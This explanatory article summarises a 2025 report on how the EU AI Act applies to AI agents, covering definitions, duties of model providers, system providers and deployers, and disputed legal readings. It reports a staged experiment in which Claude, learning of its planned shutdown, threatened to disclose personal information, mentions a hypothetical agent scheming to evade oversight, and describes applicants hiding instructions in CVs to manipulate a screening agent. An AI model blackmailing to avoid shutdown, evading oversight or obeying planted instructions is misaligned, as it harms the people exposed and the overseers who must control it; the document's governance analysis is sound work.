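# The Future Society's 2025 report on governing AI agents under the EU AI Act

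## The report and the parts of the AI Act it interprets

*Ahead of the Curve: Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* is a report on how the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue complex goals by taking actions in digital or physical settings with limited human supervision. Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet wrote it at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, which published it in June 2025. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act prohibits a few uses of AI, imposes product-safety rules on high-risk uses, and has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. It has no chapter on agents, but Oueslati and Staes-Polet argue that its rules on models and high-risk systems cover them.

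Staes-Polet (2025) presented a draft of the report in a short talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, on 22 April 2025. He named no client, and the work appears to be The Future Society's own. The organisation's *Press Room* page describes it as an independent nonprofit based in the United States and Europe. The two researchers asked how the Act applies to AI agents and what governance measures companies and users should put in place across the value chain (the sequence of businesses through which a model reaches use). They reviewed the literature they could find, interviewed some experts, and sorted the measures they had collected into a taxonomy based on the Act's articles. This is a reasonable way to read a statute and gather proposals, but it cannot show whether any of the measures would work on a real agent.

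The report's date affects how much weight its legal readings can bear. Oueslati and Staes-Polet wrote it before the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, was released in July 2025 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter*) and before those providers' legal duties began on 2 August. They therefore relied on the Act's articles, its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) and their own judgement. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) extend the 2025 analysis with the benefit of a year of official texts.

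### Two definitions of an agent

Staes-Polet defined an agent in two ways. The technical definition describes an agent's components, which are a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model and scaffolding. A GPAI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Scaffolding is the software that lets the model act, such as planning routines, memory and access to outside tools. The operational definition describes an agent's behaviour. An agent can plan and act autonomously over a long period and interact with the world.

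Under the technical definition, an agent contains both a model and the software around it, so rules about models and rules about finished systems can apply to it at once. The operational definition helps with risk because it describes the behaviour that might cause harm. The two definitions also differ slightly in what they cover. A program trained from scratch to do one narrow job can plan and act, so it can meet the operational definition, but it doesn't meet the technical one because it contains no GPAI model.

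The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that the term "AI agent" has no legal definition. It reports broad agreement that an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and act on it in ways that may affect that environment, but says only that an agent will "typically" contain at least one GPAI model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and characterises agents as carrying out sequences of actions across connected tools and data sources with little human involvement. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act without defining them. They appear in the new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

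### Why agents might raise the risk

Oueslati and Staes-Polet argue that agents amplify the existing risks of AI and create new ways for it to cause harm. Gilmurray's podcast episode *Governing AI Agents*, which summarises the published report, gives the fullest account of this part of their argument. It attributes the added risk to the same two behaviours that appear in the operational definition.

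The first is autonomous long-term planning. An agent can take many actions in a row with few human checks, so it may depart from what the user wanted for some time before anyone notices. The summary gives the example of an agent that schemes to evade oversight while covertly pursuing its own goal. The second is direct interaction with the world. A chatbot's bad suggestion usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent with access to other programs can carry it out. The summary's example is an agent connected to financial services that executes transactions so quickly that it destabilises a market.

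Both examples were hypothetical, but about two weeks after the report, dated 4 June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published an experiment that bears on the first. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount it, Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude found in the emails that the management planned to shut it down, reasoned that it could not advance its goal while offline, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was staged, and the experiment gives no estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. It suggests that the two behaviours are hard to separate, because the plan depended on what Claude had found in the emails.

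### The market in 2025 and since

According to Gilmurray, Oueslati and Staes-Polet report that roughly half the agents in the AI Agent Index, a research catalogue of deployed agents, had appeared in the second half of 2024. A less selective directory listed more than 1,300 agents. Almost three quarters of the agents in the Index operated computers or did software tasks, and few did anything in the physical world. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each released products that could operate a browser or a whole screen. The best agents still performed poorly, scoring 27% on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general AI assistants on which humans averaged 92%.

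Those figures are out of date, and the GAIA score in particular doesn't show what agents can do in late 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues write that agents have entered the mainstream and that people now use them widely to produce software, conduct business and automate everyday tasks. They also describe how uneven the progress was. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, and it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A second trial, with better models and oversight tools, went much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. That was in December 2025, a long time ago for this technology, but the episode helps explain why the 2025 question of who has to manage the risk when such a system goes wrong still matters now that agents are more widely used.

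### Systems, models and roles

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. Article 3, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". A model is usually only part of a system, and under Recital 97 it becomes one once a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. Gilmurray reports that Oueslati and Staes-Polet relied on this recital to argue that agents are AI systems, with scaffolding as the added component. The report's reading on this point looks sound, and the European Commission has since reached the same conclusion from the same recital, although it calls its views on agents preliminary.

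Chapter III of the Act regulates high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety legislation, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo an outside conformity assessment. A system can also be high-risk if it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

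Both routes depend heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This concept is harder to apply to an agent that can do many jobs than to a product with one, and lawyers disagree about how far a provider can avoid the high-risk category by disclaiming high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus has clarified the product route. Under the amended Article 6, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that serves only convenience, automation or user assistance unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that only explains a scanner's menus to hospital staff would probably fall outside that definition, but one that sets the radiation dose would fall within it.

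The Act's most demanding product rules apply to high-risk systems. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, meet quality criteria for training data, draw up technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements.

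Chapter V regulates GPAI models, whatever products they are used in. Its strictest duties fall on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, who must identify, assess and mitigate such risks. Under the Act, systemic risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact can result from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Chapter V does not regulate agents directly, but the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. A model's ability to serve as an agent therefore strengthens the case for putting its provider under the stricter duties.

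The "general-purpose AI system" falls between the two chapters. It is an AI system based on a GPAI model that can itself serve a variety of purposes. An assistant that can shop, write code and manage a calendar easily fits this definition. It is less clear whether an agent built on the same model fits if a company has confined it to processing invoices, and Oueslati and Staes-Polet left the classification of such agents open.

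The duties then attach to three roles:

- The model provider develops a GPAI model and places it on the market.
- The system provider builds an AI system, such as an agent, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.
- The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both model provider and system provider when it sells an agent that runs on its own model. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff can be both system provider and deployer. A private person who uses an agent to plan a holiday holds none of the three roles, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity.

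### One chapter, both or neither

If a travel company builds a flight-booking agent on another firm's GPAI model, Chapter V applies to the firm that made the model. The travel company has no duties under Chapter III, because booking flights is not on the Annex III list and the agent is not a safety component.

If a software company uses the same model to build an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and invites some to interview, the model's maker has the same duties as before. Chapter III also applies, because recruitment falls under employment in Annex III. The software company is the system provider, and the employer that uses the agent is the deployer. Staes-Polet showed this situation as the overlap of two circles, and Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on its most demanding version, a high-risk agent that runs on a model with systemic risk.

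A program trained from scratch to play a single video game comes under neither Chapter III nor Chapter V, because playing games is not a high-risk use and the program contains no GPAI model. Although it pursues goals and acts in a digital setting, it does not meet the report's technical definition of an agent. If its developers trained it to keep an electricity grid within safe limits, Chapter III alone could apply. For agents that do meet the definition, an upstream model provider will nearly always have duties under Chapter V, and the open question is usually whether Chapter III applies as well.

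The Act can still apply to an agent that falls outside both chapters. The European Commission points to the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require developers to build in safeguards. It also points to transparency rules for agents that interact with people or generate content.

### When the rules apply

These rules take effect at different times. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for Chapter V, and the transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The main duties for systems that are high-risk under Annex III were due to start the same day, but the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk under product legislation, the duties now apply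 from 2 August 2028. The European Union's stated reasons for the postponement include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

At the end of 2026, only the model half of the report's two-part structure applies to agents. The recruitment agent's model provider already has duties under Chapter V, while the company that sells the agent has another year, possibly longer, before the main requirements of Chapter III apply to it. A high-risk system already on the market when those requirements take effect is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. When many agents come under the high-risk rules will therefore depend on how much a provider can change an agent's model, tools or instructions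 before the change counts as significant.

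## How the report divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers

Oueslati and Staes-Polet base their division of duties on the many-hands problem, which applies well to agents. When several organisations shape what a machine does, each knows and controls only part of it. After an accident, it can be hard to find anyone who was responsible for the whole. In Gilmurray's summary of the report, the model provider knows the technology in depth, the system provider knows its own product, and the deployer sees what the agent does from minute to minute. A bad outcome may come from the model, a tool the system provider connected to it, a setting the deployer chose, or all three together. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this complicates incident reporting under the Act, which depends on a causal link between the incident and a particular system or model.

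The report assigns each firm the tasks that match its expertise, resources and information. If the law put every duty on the model provider, that firm would have to foresee thousands of products it has never seen, and might restrict the model for everyone. An employer or a hospital would have to test a model it cannot inspect or retrain if all the duties fell on deployers. The system provider usually can't change the underlying model much either, and may see little of how its customers use the product each day. Sharing the work also avoids duplication, since a model provider can build a logging tool once for all the firms that use its model.

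Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, derives a similar division from four general principles. Duties should follow control over the system, ability to foresee harm, benefit from the system, and capability to act. With agents, a firm can have some of these without the others. For example, a deployer controls whether a person checks the agent's work but may not employ anyone able to check it well.

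### Build, adapt, apply

Generally, model providers build the basic tools for safety and compliance, system providers adapt those tools to their own agent, and deployers use the agent within the rules and report what happens. Without those reports, the model and system providers would work largely from predictions. Staes-Polet illustrated this division with risk identification. The model provider identifies the general ways its model could lead to harm, the system provider turns these into specific scenarios, and the deployer does little more than fill in a form.

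The report deliberately divides duties unequally. Staes-Polet stressed that model providers bear a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise. Recital 101 of the Act also gives them a "particular role and responsibility", but its reason is that their models may form the basis of many downstream systems, whose providers need to understand the models. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that some software providers in the United States have shifted risk management onto end users who had little practical control over the risks.

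The binding counterpart, Article 55, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the models' development or use. Gilmurray says that Oueslati and Staes-Polet read this as covering risks from agents that other companies build on the model. This reading is persuasive because the article refers to the use of the model without limiting it to the provider's own products. A company whose model poses no systemic risk must still document its model and provide information under Article 53, but Article 55 does not require it to mitigate risks from agents.

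### The four groups of measures

The report sorts its ten measures into four groups: risk assessment, transparency, technical controls and human oversight. The table's three middle columns give the report's proposals as Gilmurray summarises them, and the last column gives the nearest provisions of the Act. Articles 9 to 27 and Article 72 concern only high-risk systems.

| Measure | Model provider | System provider | Deployer | Nearest provisions in the Act |
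|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment: identification | Maps broad routes to harm | Writes detailed scenarios for its product | Assesses the effect on fundamental rights | Art. 55(1)(b) for models, Art. 9 for systems, Art. 27 for some deployers |
| Risk assessment: evaluation | Runs benchmarks | Tests the specific use | Applies a basic evaluation framework | Art. 55(1)(a) for models, Arts. 9 and 15 for systems |
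| Transparency: agent identifiers and agent cards | Builds the infrastructure for identifiers | Adds identifiers and writes the card | Checks that they work | No duty to identify individual agents; Art. 13 covers instructions, Art. 50 disclosure of AI use |
| Transparency: real-time monitoring | Builds the tools and may suggest alert thresholds | Tunes the thresholds | Monitors, reports problems, suspends the agent if needed | Art. 26(5) for deployers, Art. 72 for system providers |
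| Transparency: activity logs | Builds the logging infrastructure | Sets up detailed logs and retention rules | Keeps the logs | Arts. 12 and 26(6) |
| Transparency: acceptable use policies | Sets broad rules | Adds rules for its product | Follows them | Art. 53 with Annex XII for models, Arts. 13 and 26(1) for instructions |
| Technical controls: refusal of harmful action sequences | Builds the filtering framework | Adds filters for its field and checks them | Reviews their performance | No specific duty; Arts. 15 and 55(1)(b) in general terms |
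| Technical controls: emergency shutdown | Builds the basic mechanism and reporting links to authorities | Installs it and sets the protocols | Tests it, trains staff, records shutdowns | Art. 14(4)(e) for systems, Art. 26(5) for suspension by deployers |
| Human oversight: approval checkpoints | Builds the infrastructure | Chooses the triggers and review process | Ensures that staff can judge requests | Art. 14 for systems, Arts. 4 and 26(2) for staff |
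| Human oversight: permission management | Builds the permission system | Sets permissions for the agent's job | Reviews them against actual use | No specific duty; Art. 14 in general terms |

Risk identification starts with what the agent can access. If it can move money, the assessor asks how much it could transfer, and how quickly, before anyone intervened. The assessor then evaluates how likely and severe each harm would be, using automated benchmarks and tests in which experts try to make the agent misbehave.

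The transparency measures are meant to let people see what an agent is doing. An identifier, such as a watermark or a cryptographic signature, links an action to a particular agent. An agent card describes the agent's capabilities, limits and intended use in a standard format. Monitoring tools track activity such as how long the agent has run unsupervised, how many transactions it has made and whether it has opened sensitive data, and they raise an alert when a figure passes a threshold. Logs record the agent's inputs, outputs and calls to other programs so investigators can reconstruct an incident. An acceptable use policy sets out what the agent may and may not do.

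Agents need different technical controls from chatbots because harm can build up over several steps, each of which may look harmless by itself. A chatbot's filter can examine one answer at a time, but an agent's filter also has to examine the sequence of actions and perhaps the agent's plan. If filtering fails, an emergency shutdown cuts the agent's connections to other programs and, ideally, saves its state for analysis and switches to a safe fallback.

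At an approval checkpoint, the agent stops until a person allows it to continue. Permission management is modelled on mobile phones, where an app has to ask before using the camera. An agent could similarly have access only to the tools and data it needs, or receive credentials that work for a single task.

The Act supports some of these measures more strongly than others. Activity logs have the firmest basis. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, although neither rule expressly covers the agent's internal reasoning. Article 14 also provides a clear basis for the stop control. Fine-grained permissions and identifiers for individual agents are essentially proposals.

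A more serious gap concerns the model provider's duties. The Act obliges some model providers to evaluate and mitigate risk, but no article requires them to build logging, checkpoint or shutdown tools for their customers. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code of Practice also contains no specific measures for controlling agents, such as oversight protocols or emergency stops at the model level. The first step of "build, adapt, apply" therefore depends heavily on what model providers choose to offer.

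### An illustration: screening job applicants

The recruitment agent can illustrate the scheme, although the example is not from the report. Suppose a recruitment software firm built it on another company's model, which poses systemic risk, and a private employer uses it.

The model company first identifies general risks: its model may treat people differently according to sex or ethnic origin, and it may follow instructions hidden in a document. The software firm works out how these risks could arise in hiring. An applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the agent to rank that person first, or the agent could mark down everyone with a gap in employment. The model company runs general benchmarks for both weaknesses, while the software firm tests the finished agent on pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name. The employer considers who might lose out when the agent is used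 for its own vacancies, and compares a sample of the agent's rankings with those of an experienced recruiter.

Before launch, the software firm writes an agent card listing the languages and occupations for which it has tested the agent, and it labels the agent's messages so applicants know an AI agent sent them. The model company's acceptable use policy forbids unlawful discrimination. The software firm adds a rule against searching applicants' private social media, and the employer tells its recruiters to follow both the policy and the rule.

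While the agent runs, the model company's tools record each step. The software firm sets an alert for a sudden rise in rejections, and the employer keeps the logs and responds to the alert. A filter checks for combinations of actions, such as finding an applicant's photograph, estimating her age from it and then lowering her rank. The agent can read applications and propose interview times, but it has no permission to open staff files, and a recruiter must approve each rejection before the agent sends it. If something goes badly wrong, the employer uses a stop control to cut off the agent's email access, and recruiters continue by hand.

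The best argument for the scheme is that each firm contributes something the other two would struggle to supply. But the law would not require all of these contributions, the clearest example being the employer's assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues note that employment systems often fall outside Article 27, which requires such assessments mainly from public bodies and private providers of public services. The article also requires the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to develop a questionnaire template for the assessments. The European Union amended the article in 2026 so that deployers can reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. This will make the form easier to complete, but it won't oblige a private employer to complete it.

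The model provider's share of the duties is also uncertain. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that if regulators treat biased screening as a product of downstream use, it may escape scrutiny at the level where intervention would be most effective. They think the duty to give downstream firms the information they need to comply arguably requires model providers to assess some of these risks, but its wording leaves room for dispute.

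### What the model provider can and cannot foresee

Oueslati co-wrote both the 2025 report and the 2026 paper, so the paper's criticisms are partly Oueslati's second thoughts. In one of these criticisms, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model runs within a particular agent design, with particular tools, in a particular setting. Their example is the office vending machine run by Claude, which customers derailed in ways the researchers could not have predicted. The applicants in the hiring illustration are in the same position as those customers. The model company may know that hidden instructions are generally a danger, but it cannot know that the software firm will connect the model to an archive of past hiring decisions.

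This is compatible with the report's scheme, which already leaves detailed scenarios to the system provider, but it means that the three firms cannot identify risks just once, in order. When the software firm adds a tool or the employer changes a permission, some of the earlier analysis goes out of date, and the firms have to revise it while the agent is in use.

There is still a case for acting at the model level, even though model providers have limited foresight. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some safeguards are more reliable there, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content. Otherwise every agent developer would have to build an overlapping safeguard, and some would do it badly. Model providers also have more leverage over misuse, since they decide when to release a capability and who can use it. It makes sense for them to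 handle dangers that recur across products, and for firms further down the chain to handle those that depend on how an agent is set up.

Some risks cannot be tied to a single agent. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren describes a market crash in which algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. A scheme that assigns duties one agent at a time does not obviously cover this kind of harm. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting by pooling many firms' information in the AI Office or another central body.

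### Why information is not enough

Another criticism concerns the Act's reliance on disclosure, which assumes that system providers and deployers can manage risk if the firms above them supply enough information. Article 53 requires model providers to give downstream firms a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified. A model provider could state that its model performs well on most tasks, add a few general caveats, and leave the downstream firm with few procedural ways to demand more.

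Better documents would help only up to a point. If the software firm learns that the model sometimes follows hidden instructions, it still needs a way to detect when this happens and stop the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that downstream firms need technical resources for monitoring and overriding agents as well as information about them. This criticism applies more to the Act than to the 2025 report, which recommended that model providers build such tools. That recommendation is the report's best answer to the many-hands problem, but it is also the part with the least legal force.

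The deployer's duties are weak too. Teichmann cites Article 14 to argue that whoever can intervene in real time, typically the deployer, must ensure effective human oversight, but that article is addressed to the system provider. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether deployers must implement the provider's oversight measures, even though they may be best able to control the agent. The duty to follow the provider's instructions might cover a simple approval step, but it is uncertain whether it covers anything more elaborate. A careful software firm would therefore build the approval step into the agent so that the employer cannot easily switch it off.

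The legal requirement to train staff has also weakened since 2025. The report relied on Article 4 to ensure that the people who approve an agent's actions have adequate AI literacy. At the time, the article required providers and deployers to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. Since the Digital Omnibus, it only requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

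### Written agreements with suppliers

The Act relies mainly on contracts to address gaps between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers. Article 25(4) requires the provider to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, now expressly includes AI models. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except where they supply general-purpose models.

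This partly answers the criticism of disclosure, because the agreement covers access and assistance as well as documents. The recruitment software firm could, for example, ask the model company for a test environment or for help investigating a failure. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a supplier need provide only what is necessary for a specific legal duty, and that the provider can ask for more when the input has a greater influence on the system's risk. By that test, the model company would have to provide much more than the supplier of a calendar. The Act leaves the details to the parties, and a small software firm may have little bargaining power. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but the parties would not have to use them.

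This arrangement is harder to apply to agents because they can have many suppliers. Schnurr gives the example of an agentic system that analyses job applications and draws on several models and data sources. The firm responsible for the high-risk system may be unable to identify every supplier, let alone sign a contract with each. If it rents a model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the model's maker. An agent may also call a web service while it is running, and the operator of that service may not know that a high-risk system is using it.

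Schnurr would solve this by passing information along existing contracts, with each supplier obtaining what it needs from its own suppliers. Article 25(4) would then bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* gives this reading some support, since it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", but the article itself is broader and covers inputs that are "used or integrated".

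The proposal is workable, but it would release many operators of the tools that agents call from duties. Gardhouse and colleagues consider these suppliers perhaps the hardest part of the many-hands problem, because their tools are central to what an agent can do but the suppliers are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. Schnurr's paper is also part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how far suppliers' duties extend.

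Until regulators settle the point, the safest course for the recruitment software firm is to let its agent use only tools whose suppliers have signed an agreement or are exempt. The firm would need permission management to enforce that limit, so this measure may become the practical way to comply with Article 25(4), although the Act does not specifically require it.

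## Disputed legal readings: when an agent is high-risk, who counts as its provider and who enforces

The recruitment agent was easy to classify because the software firm built and sold it for hiring. Many agents have no such fixed job. Suppose a firm sells a general office assistant that drafts letters, searches files and keeps calendars. The assistant runs on a systemic-risk model from another company. One customer, a private employer, starts using it to rank job applicants. Nobody has changed the software, but the assistant now does work that Annex III lists as high-risk. Oueslati and Staes-Polet left several legal questions about agents open, and this example raises all of them.

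### Is the assistant a general-purpose AI system?

As Gilmurray summarises the report, the answer depends on whether an agent is still general enough once its provider has configured it. Oueslati and Staes-Polet took this test from Recital 100, which, like the definition in Article 3(66), refers to the capability to serve a variety of purposes. The office assistant clearly passes this test, even though the employer decided to use it for hiring, because the test concerns what the system can do.

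The argument for classifying an invoice-only agent more narrowly depends largely on how its maker set the limit. If the limit is only a line in the agent's instructions, a user may be able to override it with a prompt, and it would be odd to say that the agent had lost its other capabilities. The argument is much stronger if the maker has removed the other tools and blocked unrelated requests. Neither the recital nor the definition indicates how firm the limit has to be.

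The European Commission does not address this point in its FAQ on agents. It writes that agents are not a separate category under the Act and that the definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. That only partly answers another of the report's open questions, whether an agent is legally distinct from its model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* answers more directly by defining agents as AI systems. On that view, the assistant and its model are two regulated objects with two providers. This is the better reading, since a model that runs in hundreds of products can't be the same thing as any one of them.

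The model company's duties do not depend on any of this. Oueslati and Staes-Polet proposed reading Article 55 so that these duties cover downstream agents of either kind, and the FAQ supports this by saying that the company's risk management has to consider agentic use. In his April 2025 talk, Staes-Polet went further and said that model providers need to be "held liable" when others build agents on their models. The Act requires these companies to manage risk and allows regulators to fine them, but it does not go as far as establishing who compensates a rejected applicant.

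### Can the maker exclude hiring?

The assistant's maker would probably prefer to stay out of the high-risk category. The easiest way to try is a blanket exclusion telling customers not to use the product for anything in Annex III. The Act gives this some support because the provider specifies the intended purpose, so a forbidden use looks like misuse.

Oueslati and Staes-Polet doubted that a provider could define such an exclusion without being arbitrary or enforce it technically. For example, if the office assistant can compare any two documents, it can compare two CVs, and a filter for the word "CV" will not stop a user who asks it to rank "the attached files". Gardhouse and colleagues, citing an article by Rolf Schwartmann and Kai Zenner, also say it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond an agent's stated purpose to how people actually use it.

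Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, a disclaimer alone would not exclude high-risk uses from a system's intended purpose. Authorities would consider everything the provider tells its customers, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documentation. If these materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, those uses would become part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote it.

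An assistant advertised for "any office task", without mentioning hiring, would therefore be high-risk before any customer had used it to rank applicants. It would also be high-risk if its terms forbade recruitment but a sales video showed a manager using it to shortlist applicants. If the maker excluded recruitment in every document and kept it out of the advertising, the assistant would probably not be high-risk, even though it could still rank applicants.

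The draft sets a usable standard for exclusions, which must be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. But this passage does not require the maker to block the excluded use, so the problem of enforcement remains largely unsolved. Gardhouse and colleagues read the passage a little more strictly. In their summary, a disclaimer fails where the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, whereas in the draft it fails because of how the provider presents and promotes the product. This difference matters for general agents because almost any use of them is foreseeable.

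A provider could also challenge how the draft treats uses that the provider's documentation doesn't mention. The Commission repeats that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet it allows foreseeability to help bring a use inside that purpose when the provider has not excluded it. Failing to exclude a use is not obviously the same as specifying it. Still, the Commission's approach is more sensible than the opposite reading, which would reward vague documentation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final wording may also differ, since according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation was open until 23 June 2026 and the Commission was expected to adopt a final text afterwards.

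The maker might argue instead that a recruiter always makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the Annex III areas, such as those that only carry out a preparatory task. But another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that a system cannot use this exemption if it profiles people as defined in EU data protection law. Ranking applicants by suitability for a job almost certainly counts as profiling.

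### Would a longer Annex III help?

Oueslati and Staes-Polet took these difficulties as a sign that Annex III, which legislators mostly wrote before considering agents, might need updating. Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to the annex without a new legislative proposal. Gilmurray gives two of the report's examples of agents in Annex III areas: an AI tutor that forms a close bond with a student and then steers them towards harmful content, and a campaigning agent that targets individual voters across several platforms.

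The Commission published its first review of the Annex III list a day after the draft guidelines and proposed no additions. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Many member states told the Commission they saw no need for changes, while about a fifth of the 547 responses to a public consultation suggested additions or extensions.

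The Commission gave the report's two examples little support. It concluded that systems for independent learning do not pose a comparable risk in most cases, and it found no incidents involving them. It was more concerned about AI companions and mental support chatbots, which it will monitor. Annex III already lists systems intended to influence how people vote, and the Commission left the question of whether this covers some political disinformation to the classification guidelines.

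However, this is weak evidence that the list suits agents. The Commission examined 3,791 reported incidents, but they dated from January 2024 to May 2025, before agents came into wide use. The short summaries in the database also often left out details needed to classify the incidents. The high-risk rules had not yet started to apply, so nobody had experience enforcing them.

A longer list would do little about the office assistant anyway. Hiring is already on the list, and the Commission mentions CV scanning among the incidents that existing entries probably cover. The assistant is hard to classify because it has no single purpose to compare with the list. Adding entries under Article 7 cannot solve that problem, because each new entry must also describe an intended use.

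### Does scaffolding create a new model?

Oueslati and Staes-Polet also asked whether an agent might count as a modified GPAI model. If it did, the assistant's maker would take on duties under Chapter V in addition to its duties for the system. The idea has some merit, because scaffolding can greatly change what a model can do. For example, a model that could only describe a spreadsheet can, with the right tools, edit it and email it.

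The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models make this reading unlikely. According to a passage quoted by the news site PYMNTS, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the indicative criterion as a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵.

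A downstream firm often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model, so the guidelines provide fallback thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, these are a third of 10²³ operations for GPAI models in general and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

Adding a calendar, a memory and access to email involves no training, so the assistant's maker falls far below the threshold. Fine-tuning the model on a few thousand office documents would normally fall well short of it too. Scaffolding such as the calendar and memory counts as integrating the model into a system, not modifying it. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the guidelines draw this distinction, and that a company that only integrates a model is unlikely to have to comply with the GPAI rules.

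The criterion is only indicative, and computing power is a rough proxy for a change in capabilities, so someone could still argue that scaffolding significantly changes a model if it gives the model dangerous new abilities. But scaffolding doesn't alter the model itself, which weakens that argument. A firm more plausibly modifies a model when it takes another developer's public weights and trains the model at length to act as an agent. Even then, Recital 109 limits the firm's duties to its own modification.

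### When the employer becomes the provider

The maker is the assistant's system provider when it first sells the product, but Article 25(1) can transfer that role. A customer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly includes GPAI systems and is the one that might apply to the employer.

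The employer's role depends on whether the maker excluded hiring from the assistant's intended uses. If the maker advertised the assistant for everything, the assistant was high-risk from the start, and the employer is only a deployer. If the maker consistently excluded hiring, the employer may become the provider, with all of a provider's duties for software it did not write.

It is less clear how much use changes a system's purpose. An employer that routinely uses it to rank every applicant has a weak case that the purpose is unchanged. A recruiter who once pastes in two CVs and asks which is better has arguably just misused the product. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain these situations in more detail.

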